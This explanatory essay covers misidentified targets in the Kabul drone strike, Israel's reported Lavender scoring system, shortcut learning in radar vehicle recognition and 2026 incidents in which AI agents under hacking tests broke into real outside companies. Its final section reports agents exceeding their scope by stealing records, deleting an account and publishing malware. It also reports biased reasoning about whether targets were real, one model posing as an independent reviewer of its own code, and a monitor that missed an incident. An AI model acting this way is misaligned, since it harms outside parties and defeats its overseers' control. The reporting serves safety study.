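The signs that analysts relied on in the Kabul drone strike can be checked unusually well. U.S. Central Command (2021) published a briefing in which its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, described the car's movements almost minute by minute. New York Times reporters reconstructed the same day from security cameras and interviews, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted their account as *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*,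 adds the analysts' reasoning from 66 pages of Central Command's investigation, which the Times obtained through a lawsuit.

| Sign | How analysts read it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Toyota Corolla | Intelligence reports kept mentioning one | The aid group owned it, and the model is very common in Kabul |
| A stop at 8:52 to collect a bag | A visit to an Islamic State compound | Ahmadi's boss lived there and had asked him to fetch a laptop |
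| Many stops on an "erratic route" | An attempt to avoid cameras | He was driving colleagues to and from work, and to a police station to ask permission to hand out food |
| Containers and packages in the boot | Explosives, judging by their size and the care taken with them | He was taking water home because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped |
| A man at the gate and someone running in the courtyard | Accomplices at a staging site | A cousin had come to greet him, and the children had run out to meet the car |
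| A large fireball after the missile hit | Proof that the car carried explosives | Probably a propane tank behind the car |

The make of car narrowed the search very little. Corollas account for up to 90 per cent of cars in Afghanistan, according to an estimate in The Dallas Express. That sounds too high, but even if only one car in 20 was a white Corolla, Kabul would have had thousands of them.

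The case against Ahmadi therefore rested mainly on the 8:52 stop. McKenzie insisted that the compound was linked to Islamic State, saying that militants fired rockets at the airport from there the next morning. But according to Khan, CENTCOM's investigation put the launch site about 200 metres from the compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. The director's family told the Times they had lived in their house for 40 years. The analysts may have had correct intelligence about the neighbourhood and the type of car but picked the wrong house and the wrong car.

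Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reached a similar view in the official review. He said the failure was likely in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house" (*‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Sari would call this a failure of individuation.

After that stop, the analysts interpreted ordinary errands in light of what they already believed, as the *Vincennes*'s crew had done with the airliner's altitude. The laptop bag alarmed them because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. That morning, around the time Ahmadi's colleagues were unloading the car, a report came in that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies.

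If there was an even chance that the analysts had the right house, and an even chance that a white Corolla visiting the right house was the attack car, the chance that they were following the attacker was about 25 per cent. If an aid worker is as likely as a bomber to make stops, carry bags and load containers, seeing six such signs leaves that chance unchanged. But if the analysts treated each sign as twice as likely to come from a bomber, eight hours of watching could have raised their estimate to 96 per cent without adding any information.

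Some observations weighed against a strike. The car spent much of the day at an aid group's office and stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, although the Taliban and Islamic State are enemies. One witness told investigators that new intelligence indicated the airport attack had been postponed to the following day, but the strike team feared losing the car. Video showed a child in the compound about two minutes before launch, but Said told reporters that the team "100% did not pick up on the children", according to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. CIA drone footage also showed children moments before impact.

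The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises Said's classified report, which was based on interviews with 29 people. He found no violation of law, and blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Supporting staff, for example, could give the strike team more context only through a chat system. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing and a review of how teams check for civilians.

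Said advised against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes, because this team had worked under time pressure and a very high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. McKenzie's briefing partly supports both views. He said "this was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had no time to establish a pattern of life, meaning a person's usual routine. A week of watching might have shown Ahmadi commuting to the same office every day, but this would have helped only if somebody had been looking for signs that he was harmless.

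The first official accounts of who had died relied on the same signs as the decision to strike. CENTCOM said on the day of the strike that it had "no indications" of civilian deaths, although analysts concluded within three hours that the strike had killed at least three children. Three days later, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, called the strike "righteous" and said it had killed an Islamic State facilitator. He cited secondary explosions as evidence that the car had carried a bomb, but the Times found no trace of a second, more powerful blast.

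The Pentagon corrected its account a week after the Times named Ahmadi and his American employer and published the employer's security camera footage of him filling water containers with a hose. Few people killed by drones have an employer whose cameras could provide such evidence.

### Lavender

In Kabul, people combined the signs themselves. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, describes an Israeli program that combined such signs by computer for most of the population of Gaza. The article, published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call, relies on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

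1. Engineers gave the program surveillance data on people whom the army already considered members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.
2. The program learned which features were common among them.
3. It searched for those features in the rest of the population and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
4. Officers chose a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets.

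Abraham takes his examples of features from a 2021 book about a machine like Lavender, written under a pen name by a man he identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Lavender's actual list of features is not public. Frequent changes of phone and address would also fit a family that has fled bombing several times.

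At its peak the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer told Abraham that the number kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when marked people had gone home. According to Democracy Now!, its purpose was to help the army attack them there at night, when they were with their families, so a wrong score could lead to the deaths of a whole household.

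According to a passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had marked someone. One officer called himself and his colleagues a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each person, just to make sure the target was male. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would also catch few mistakes. If 95 per cent of the people wrongly marked were men, it would remove only one error in 20.

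The Israeli military denies much of this. It told reporters that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It says that analysts use information-management tools to gather and compare intelligence, and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing sources. The AI Incident Database also quotes the military as saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify each target, and reports that it rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In November 2023, the military had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

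The disagreement is partly about words, since a database that ranks people by likely membership could fit both descriptions. Both accounts could also be accurate, because the statement about independent examinations describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. In 1994, the daily habits of American crews over Iraq differed from their written procedures in the same way. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each name and how often they rejected one would help settle this, but the military has not published any.

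### What a 10 per cent error rate can mean

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They concluded that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the lists. An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked.

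Sampling error is the smallest problem with this figure. If 30 of 300 people sampled were misidentified, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 13 per cent, or very roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. That range applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample, and a lower threshold would probably have produced a larger share of errors.

The same result can also sound far more reassuring. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so a system that wrongly marked 3,700 of them would have correctly left unmarked more than 99.8 per cent of the people who were not militants. Both figures are accurate, but only the 10 per cent figure gives the share of people on the list who were wrongly marked.

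The larger problem is that the checkers reportedly counted a identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that its training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Under Melzer's guidance, the checkers would instead have asked whether each person had a continuous combat function. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the people correctly marked as affiliated had no such function.

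| What counts as correct | Correct per 100 marked | Wrong per 100 marked | Wrong among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with Hamas | 90 | 10 | 3,700 |
| Has a continuous combat function | 60 | 40 | 14,800 |

Both rows use the same program and list. The figure in the second row would be smaller if Israeli lawyers took a wider view of membership than the ICRC does, so the error rate depends partly on an unresolved legal argument.

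If the checkers confirmed a man's affiliation from the same phone records that had raised his score, they were measuring only how often their judgment matched the program's. Both could misclassify a man who had been given a militant's old phone. The checkers may also have cleared some fighters who hid their role well. A sample can measure errors only if its labels come from other evidence, such as captured membership lists or interviews with people who knew the person.

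### Machines and human analysts

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that, as of May, listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had by then counted some 53,000 deaths, and Israeli commanders had spoken publicly of almost 20,000 militants killed. The military disputed the reported figures. The list can't be used to calculate Lavender's error rate, because it omits fighters whom nobody identified and doesn't show which strikes began with a Lavender score. But the gap between 8,900 and 20,000 shows how much a count of militants killed can depend on whether each one has to be identified by name.

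Armies also use data to estimate who else is near a target. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes material that the Israeli military put online, apparently by mistake, and that the group found in May 2024. The material seemed to come from systems for monitoring evacuations and projecting how many civilians an attack in a given area would harm. People who stayed behind but do not appear in the data are false negatives in such a projection.

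In Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (2026), Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot call on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules are in place. They acknowledge that some governments expect the technology to protect civilians better, but argue that so far it has brought more attacks "with scant human evaluation". They give no figures for this. The testimony about Lavender is consistent with their claim, but it covers only one army in the first months of one war.

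Defenders of these systems can reply that people working without them also make terrible mistakes. The official accounts of the Kabul strike attribute the mistaking of water for explosives to human interpretation, not to an algorithm. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) quotes CENTCOM's acknowledgement that mistakes happen "even with the best technology in the world", through incomplete information or misinterpretation. Analysts may become more suspicious after a bomb kills their colleagues, as one had three days before the Kabul strike, but a program applies the same threshold to everybody before and after such an attack. Engineers can also rerun the program on old cases to look for faults, which nobody can do with an analyst's state of mind.

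These are real advantages, but a program that learns from analysts' labels also learns their mistakes and repeats them wherever the same features occur. A lower error rate can also endanger more people if the program proposes more targets. If analysts propose 100 targets and get 20 per cent wrong, they wrongly endanger 20 people. A program with half their error rate that proposes 1,000 targets wrongly endangers 100. The book that Abraham quotes describes people as a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. The machine was meant to widen this bottleneck, but it also left less time to notice that a particular man was a rescue worker.

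A fair comparison of analysts and a program would give both the same intelligence on past cases in which investigators later established who the person was, and would require both to select the same number of targets. No army appears to have published such a comparison.

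## Target recognition learned from examples

The Israeli army's Lavender system reportedly learned what militants have in common from data on people the army already considered militants. Developers train programs to recognise vehicles in much the same way, using labelled pictures.

1. People collect images and label each one with the type of vehicle it shows.
2. A neural network, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, turns each image into a score for every type.
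3. Training compares the scores with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly, so that the correct type will score higher next time. It goes through the whole collection many times.
4. Developers test the network on labelled images that they kept out of training.

The intended category enters this process only through the labels. Nobody states the proxy, so it can be any measurable difference between the tank pictures and the other pictures, including one the photographer never noticed. A weapon that learns the features of its targets, such as the SPICE-250, has this kind of proxy.

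Testing on images left out of training may not reveal a bad proxy, because those images usually come from the same collection and so contain the same accidental differences.

### The tank legend

A well-known story illustrates the danger. In a common version, the US Army photographed woods with and without camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained a network on half of the pictures, and it sorted the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried new photographs, the network did no better than chance. Someone eventually noticed that the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

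Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, looked for the original source of the tank story and could not find one. When authors cite a source, the citations lead back only to recent ones, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published the story twice in 1992, calling it a legend in only one of them. Versions differ on the decade, the kind of tank and whether the misleading cue was clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed, and one person remembered hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons.

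The story probably grew out of a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled asking at a talk in the early 1960s about a network that could detect tanks. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Branwen thinks the speakers were Laveen Kanal and a colleague, whose project removed differences in overall brightness when it prepared its aerial photographs. The Army then classified their final reports, so they could not easily have answered a rumour. This account of the origin is itself a reconstruction, but the story is not evidence of anything, because it has been retold for decades without a source.

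One real case comes from a project by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich to recognise 54 kinds of insect. Students photographed the specimens in alcohol one box, and therefore one kind, at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The network did surprisingly well, but a map of the image areas that influenced its answers showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. Branwen also lists a case that did not involve computers. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained anti-tank dogs on its own tanks, and in battle the dogs sought out Soviet tanks, apparently because they recognised the fuel.

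### Why training favours a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. A model can learn to rely on a shortcut during training even when a sound feature is available.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training images, half of tanks and half of lorries. The vehicle's shape, as measured by the sensor, gives the correct answer for 95 per cent of them. Nearly all the tanks happen to stand on gravel and nearly all the lorries on grass, so the ground gives the correct answer for 98 per cent. In the field, each kind of vehicle appears equally often on gravel and grass.

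| Feature | Correct per 1,000 images in the collection | Correct per 1,000 images in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 980 | 500 |
| Shape | 950 | 950 |

Training reduces errors on the collection, so it favours recognising targets by the ground rather than by their shape. Testing on unused images from the same collection would seem to confirm this choice, because the ground is three points more accurate than shape there too. In the field, it is 45 points less accurate than shape.

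Letting the network use both features does not help. If their errors are independent, the features disagree on 68 of the 1,000 training images. The ground gives the correct label in 49 of those and the shape in 19, so following the ground whenever they conflict fits the training images best. In the field they conflict on 500 images, and the shape gives the correct label in 475.

More varied training images would help. If more than one in 16 came from places where the ground gives no clue to the vehicle, identifying vehicles by the ground would be right less than 95 per cent of the time overall, and training would favour using their shape.

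### Radar images of vehicles and the ground around them

The best public evidence of this effect in military target recognition comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes and works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. The surrounding ground also returns echoes, called clutter.

MSTAR, a collection that two US military research agencies released in the late 1990s, contains radar images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. It has been the main public test in the field for more than 25 years, and modern networks identify about 99 per cent of its test images correctly.

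Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained separate copies of a modern network on different parts of these images. Copies given whole images scored 99.1 per cent. Copies given images with a large central square blacked out, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of clutter, still scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Copies given only a smaller square containing the vehicle scored 98.5 per cent. The vehicle is therefore enough for a high score, but a network can also classify most of the images correctly from the surrounding clutter.

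The likely cause is the way the military collected the images. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the pictures of one type of vehicle often had the same background. The sites were all flat grassland, but *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the height, density and water content of vegetation change its radar echoes. The training and test images also came from similar scenes, with the radar pointed down at angles only two degrees apart. A network that learned a vehicle's patch of grass could identify the vehicle by it in the test, as Dietterich's network used the bubbles. Details of the collection that might confirm this are not public.

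Clutter could also help for a legitimate reason. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues note in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that some radar waves bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so echoes that appear beside the vehicle can contain information about its shape. This probably explains little of Shaya's result. Enlarging the blacked-out square from 64 to 96 pixels a side removed much of the area next to the vehicle, but accuracy fell only from 74.9 to 73.3 per cent.

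### New terrain and new angles

ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection, contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes and was meant to avoid MSTAR's dependence on a single kind of setting. When the training and test images came from the same scenes, Shaya's network still identified 63.3 per cent of the vehicles with the vehicle removed, whereas guessing would identify 2.5 per cent. Shaya then trained networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on images of a factory area, a town and woodland.

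| What the network saw | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network did better in the new scenes when most of the ground was hidden, so the ground was causing some of its errors. But this recovered only eight of the 74 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may come from the ground, because a typical vehicle's outline box fills only about a third of the square. The vehicle's own echoes may also look different among buildings and trees.

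Branwen argued that image recognisers rarely fail as badly as the one in the legend, because developers usually start with a network trained on a huge variety of pictures, and few shortcuts work on all of them. People routinely use such networks successfully in new settings. But radar images are harder to obtain than photographs, and general training on them has not solved the problem so far. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it scored only 16.8 per cent in the new scenes. On familiar scenes with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X beat the ordinary network by four to six points, which shows that it can get more information from the ground, though not necessarily that it uses the ground more when the vehicle is visible.

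Accuracy also depends on the radar's downward viewing angle. When this angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, average accuracy was 57 per cent. It fell to 39 per cent at a 30-degree difference and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same.

Adding steep-angle training images for only some target types made recognition of the others worse. Networks trained on all 40 types only at 15 degrees were 22.4 per cent accurate at 60 degrees. Shaya then trained the network on images of 30 types at both angles. Accuracy at 60 degrees on the other ten types fell to 9 per cent, and the network labelled almost nine in ten of their images as one of the 30. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, treating any target seen from a steep angle as one of those 30 types. A user would have seen respectable results for the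 30 types, and no "unknown" label to show that the steep-angle training images left out the other ten.

An Air Force experiment had produced a similar failure by 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a program that had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle did well under perfect conditions, but failed after a subtle change, when testers had it look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong", and HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that it was right about 25 per cent of the time while showing 90 per cent confidence.

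A confidence threshold gives little protection against this kind of error. Shaya proposes a check based on the viewing angle, which the operator always knows. If the network has no training images of a possible vehicle type near that angle, the system would pass the picture to an analyst. This would catch a gap in the angles covered by the training images, but not an unfamiliar landscape.

An operational example comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video and other imagery. According to an April 2026 account by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Maven's training data came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it proved of little use for following refugees when Russia invaded Ukraine. The remedy was to add new satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. The group cites a podcast interview and gives no accuracy figures. The remedy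 depended on having time to collect the images, which an army may not have when it enters a country suddenly.

### Testing which features a recogniser uses

Shaya's networks that were given only the ground show how much information the ground contains, but not how much a network trained on whole pictures depends on it. To measure that dependence, other researchers have tested trained networks directly.

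Belloni and colleagues blacked out parts of the MSTAR test images. A network's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 27 per cent when they hid the vehicle, and to 33 per cent when they hid only the clutter. From the vehicle alone, the network identified 99 per cent of one type, an air-defence vehicle, but only 16 per cent of T-72 tanks. For the T-72, the figure rose to 94 per cent when the clutter was also visible. A commander who knew only the overall accuracy would not know that the network was using different evidence for different targets.

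These results also need some caution, because a network trained only on images without blacked-out areas may fail for that reason alone. The network also classified one truck correctly 97 per cent of the time from clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that "truck" may simply have been its default answer for unclear images.

Li and colleagues divided the credit for correct answers among the vehicle, its shadow and the background clutter. They calculated each region's Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to the score for the correct type across every order in which the regions could be added. Clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent across eight networks. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, also had the largest clutter share, so a buyer choosing by accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on clutter.

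A more practical test puts the same vehicle on different ground. Peng and colleagues replaced the clutter in the test images with real clutter from elsewhere in the MSTAR data, and the accuracy of six networks fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. They then retrained the networks on pairs of images of the same vehicle, one with its original background and one with a blank or random background, and penalised differences in how the network represented the two. After retraining, changing the clutter lowered accuracy by less than five points.

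Most of the retrained networks scored slightly lower on the original test because they no longer used a clue that worked there. A developer who judged them only by that test would have rejected the improvement. The retraining also left other weaknesses. Making the ground brighter relative to the vehicle still lowered the scores of three of the six networks by 17 to 22 points.

All of these methods require someone to suspect a particular feature first. Peng and colleagues could remove the influence of the background because they already knew about it and had outlines of every vehicle. Maps of influential image areas need less guesswork, but they don't identify which feature in those areas affected the network's output. Dietterich could recognise a bubble in the area a map highlighted. Untrained people cannot tell the vehicles apart in radar images, so a bright patch on such a map may mean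 little to them. The tests therefore only partly answer Article 36's objection that commanders cannot know which physical characteristics will trigger a learned profile.

Decoys require separate tests. A recogniser that ignores the ground could still mistake a good imitation for the real vehicle, because the imitation is meant to have the same measurable features. No public results from 2025 or 2026 appear to show how well current systems resist decoys. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects adversaries to exploit learned systems and wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The certification would include a record of the training data, the tests performed and the known ways the system fails. Adding Shaya's ground-only and vehicle-only checks to that record would take little extra computing, since they need two more training runs for each setting.

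## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests in 2026

A vehicle recogniser labels an image, and a weapon or a person carries out any attack. AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use networks for hours at a time, also choose what to act on. In 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, agents from several companies broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests.

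Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It began searching its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what the search found. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of the models' behavior and added a fourth incident. A scan of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

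### What the testers told the models

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret, the flag. The intended category was therefore the machines inside the exercise. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but not which machines they could attack or where they could look for the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet without either company noticing.

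The instructions gave the models a simple proxy for whether a machine belonged to the exercise, since an agent without internet access could reach only machines that did. But the agents had internet access, so they could also reach millions of machines outside the exercise. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 made a similar inference from the rule that no friendly aircraft entered the zone before them.

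| Model | What it apparently took as a sign of scope | Contrary evidence | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It could reach the machines, and a group of them had all started at the same time, as in a new exercise | It noted three times that machines might be unrelated to its task | Took control of an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information |
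| Claude Opus 4.7 | A reachable company had almost the same name as the fictional target | A working website with more than 400 users | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It treated everything it could reach as a simulated internet | Real domain names, genuine security certificates and checks against automated sign-ups | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
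| Internal research model | Machines had addresses near its target's, so it took them for other competitors' targets | Genuine security certificates and, later, a real company's name | Broke into one outside system and downloaded files, then stopped |

Three of the models had first lost their target or failed to get the flag from it. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the intended machine without finding the flag. All three still had an instruction to attack, and they turned to whatever most resembled a permitted target. Similarly, in 2003 a Patriot interceptor that found no ballistic missile locked on to an F/A-18.

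### Permission as a target category

A machine is in scope when someone with the authority to permit an attack on it has done so. Its name, address and behaviour do not establish that permission, just as a radar's signal does not establish which army owns it. Testers can make permission easy to check by listing the machines an agent may attack. Being on the list then defines a machine as in scope, because the list itself grants the permission.

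Without a list, two of the models focused on whether the systems they found were real or simulated, which does not determine whether they were allowed to attack them. A company may hire hackers to attack its real network, and an exercise may contain simulated machines that are off limits, such as the one that keeps score.

Opus 4.7 wrote that the website was real, but when Anthropic questioned it, it usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Anthropic then replayed the moment many times, with and without changes to the evidence. Without changes, the model acted against the website 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record for a business several years old made almost no difference (67 per cent). A notice from the website that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm instruction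 from the operator reduced it to zero.

The model could also reason about permission when someone raised it. When asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75 per cent of samples, but when asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's system, it answered every time that it had no permission. In the replays, it raised ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5 per cent of the time.

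### Evidence the models discounted

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. It based this view partly on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as simulated. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from that reasoning. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

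Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it decided it was in a simulation. One reason was that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in about 1 per cent of its actions. The crew of the *Vincennes* had similarly held a mistaken view of Flight 655 while their consoles showed its true altitude.

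Besides reading the evidence in a biased way, the model often went ahead even after noting that its target might be real. Anthropic tested this by adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without them. When a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not publish the software by its original route, but it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 per cent of replays.

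In one replay, Anthropic asked the model for the chance that its target was real, and the model estimated 5 per cent. If breaking into an innocent company does 100 times as much harm as abandoning one exercise, the rule used earlier for firing on aircraft allows the model to continue only when the probability that the target belongs to the exercise is above 99 per cent. That probability was 95 per cent by the model's estimate, so it should have stopped. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model had received no new evidence, but it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent, or less, which is about the level at which the rule would allow it to continue.

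The research model took more care and tested whether the internet was real, but it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It counted 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy shown the same observations one at a time counted 66 per cent. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped. That may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from the same point.

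Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. However, Mythos 5's own account is harder to trust because it acknowledged possible real harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the question included a promise to keep them private, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

### Meta and Google

Irregular also tested models for Meta and Google. Meta's case became public in August. Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving its Muse Spark model internet access, according to a CNN report published by ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). The model then broke into another company and, according to The Information, changed that company's internal system. Irregular called the cause "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic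 had disclosed. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. The published accounts do not explain why the model treated the company as a target, so it is unclear which of Anthropic's cases this most resembles.

In May, Google's Gemini entered three websites that it mistook for targets within the scope of its test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a log of such incidents, quotes Google's statement that the model ended each intrusion once it identified the company as real. On that account, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7, which identified a company as real and continued. But Google has not published replays that would show how reliably Gemini stops, or how much contrary evidence it disregarded before stopping. Google learned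 of the intrusions at the end of July and judged that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

The Next Web (2026) describes the shared tester as a single point of failure, so the incidents are poor evidence that several companies made the same mistake independently. They do suggest that models can respond differently to similar faults in a test.

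### Wrong specification or poor judgement

The incidents can be blamed on the testers, who gave the models a false description of the network and no list of targets, or on the models, which had enough evidence to stop. Sealing the network would prevent harm to outsiders in either case, so safe tests after that repair will not show which was at fault.

If the specification was at fault, models should stay within the stated limits once testers also state the scope correctly, even when they cannot complete the task. If the models' judgement was at fault, they will still sometimes find reasons to exceed those limits, and will do so in other work where the network has to stay open.

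Some of Anthropic's replays support the first explanation. An operator's instruction was enough to stop Opus 4.7. When Anthropic gave the research model a working way to abandon the task without penalty, the model always abandoned it within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

Other results support the second. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Correct instructions about scope were therefore not enough to prevent harm. These rates may overstate how often this would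 happen in ordinary use, because the program running the exercises is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only when they described their surroundings as simulated, and this time that description was correct.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access, so its case comes closer to a test without the network fault. Willison quotes its finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, most of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious instance, the model apparently mistook an outside software project for part of its task. It then used a second account, posing as an independent reviewer, to vouch for its own malicious code. Anthropic's finding of no concealment does not cover this case. How strongly the case counts against the model depends on how clearly the institute had stated the scope.

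The test and the model share the blame differently across Anthropic's four incidents. The early Opus 4.6 had no working way to give up, so much of the fault lies with the test. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real, so the false claim about the internet explains little of what it did, though the missing list of targets explains a good deal. The false claim explains Mythos 5's initial mistake, but not the well over a thousand further actions it took on the real internet, or its readiness to continue after admitting that the target might be real.

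Anthropic was assessing its own products and had already changed its mind once. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

### Changes to tests and training

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers should check before every evaluation that the network is sealed and that the task can be solved. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.

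Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the claim becomes false, and an agent that was told it is more likely to explain away evidence that it has reached the real internet. An instruction would still apply, so the agent would have a reason to stop when it saw that evidence.

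When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, a new monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that an older kind of monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. The wingman over Iraq was a weak check for the same reason, because the lead pilot's report had led him to expect Hinds.

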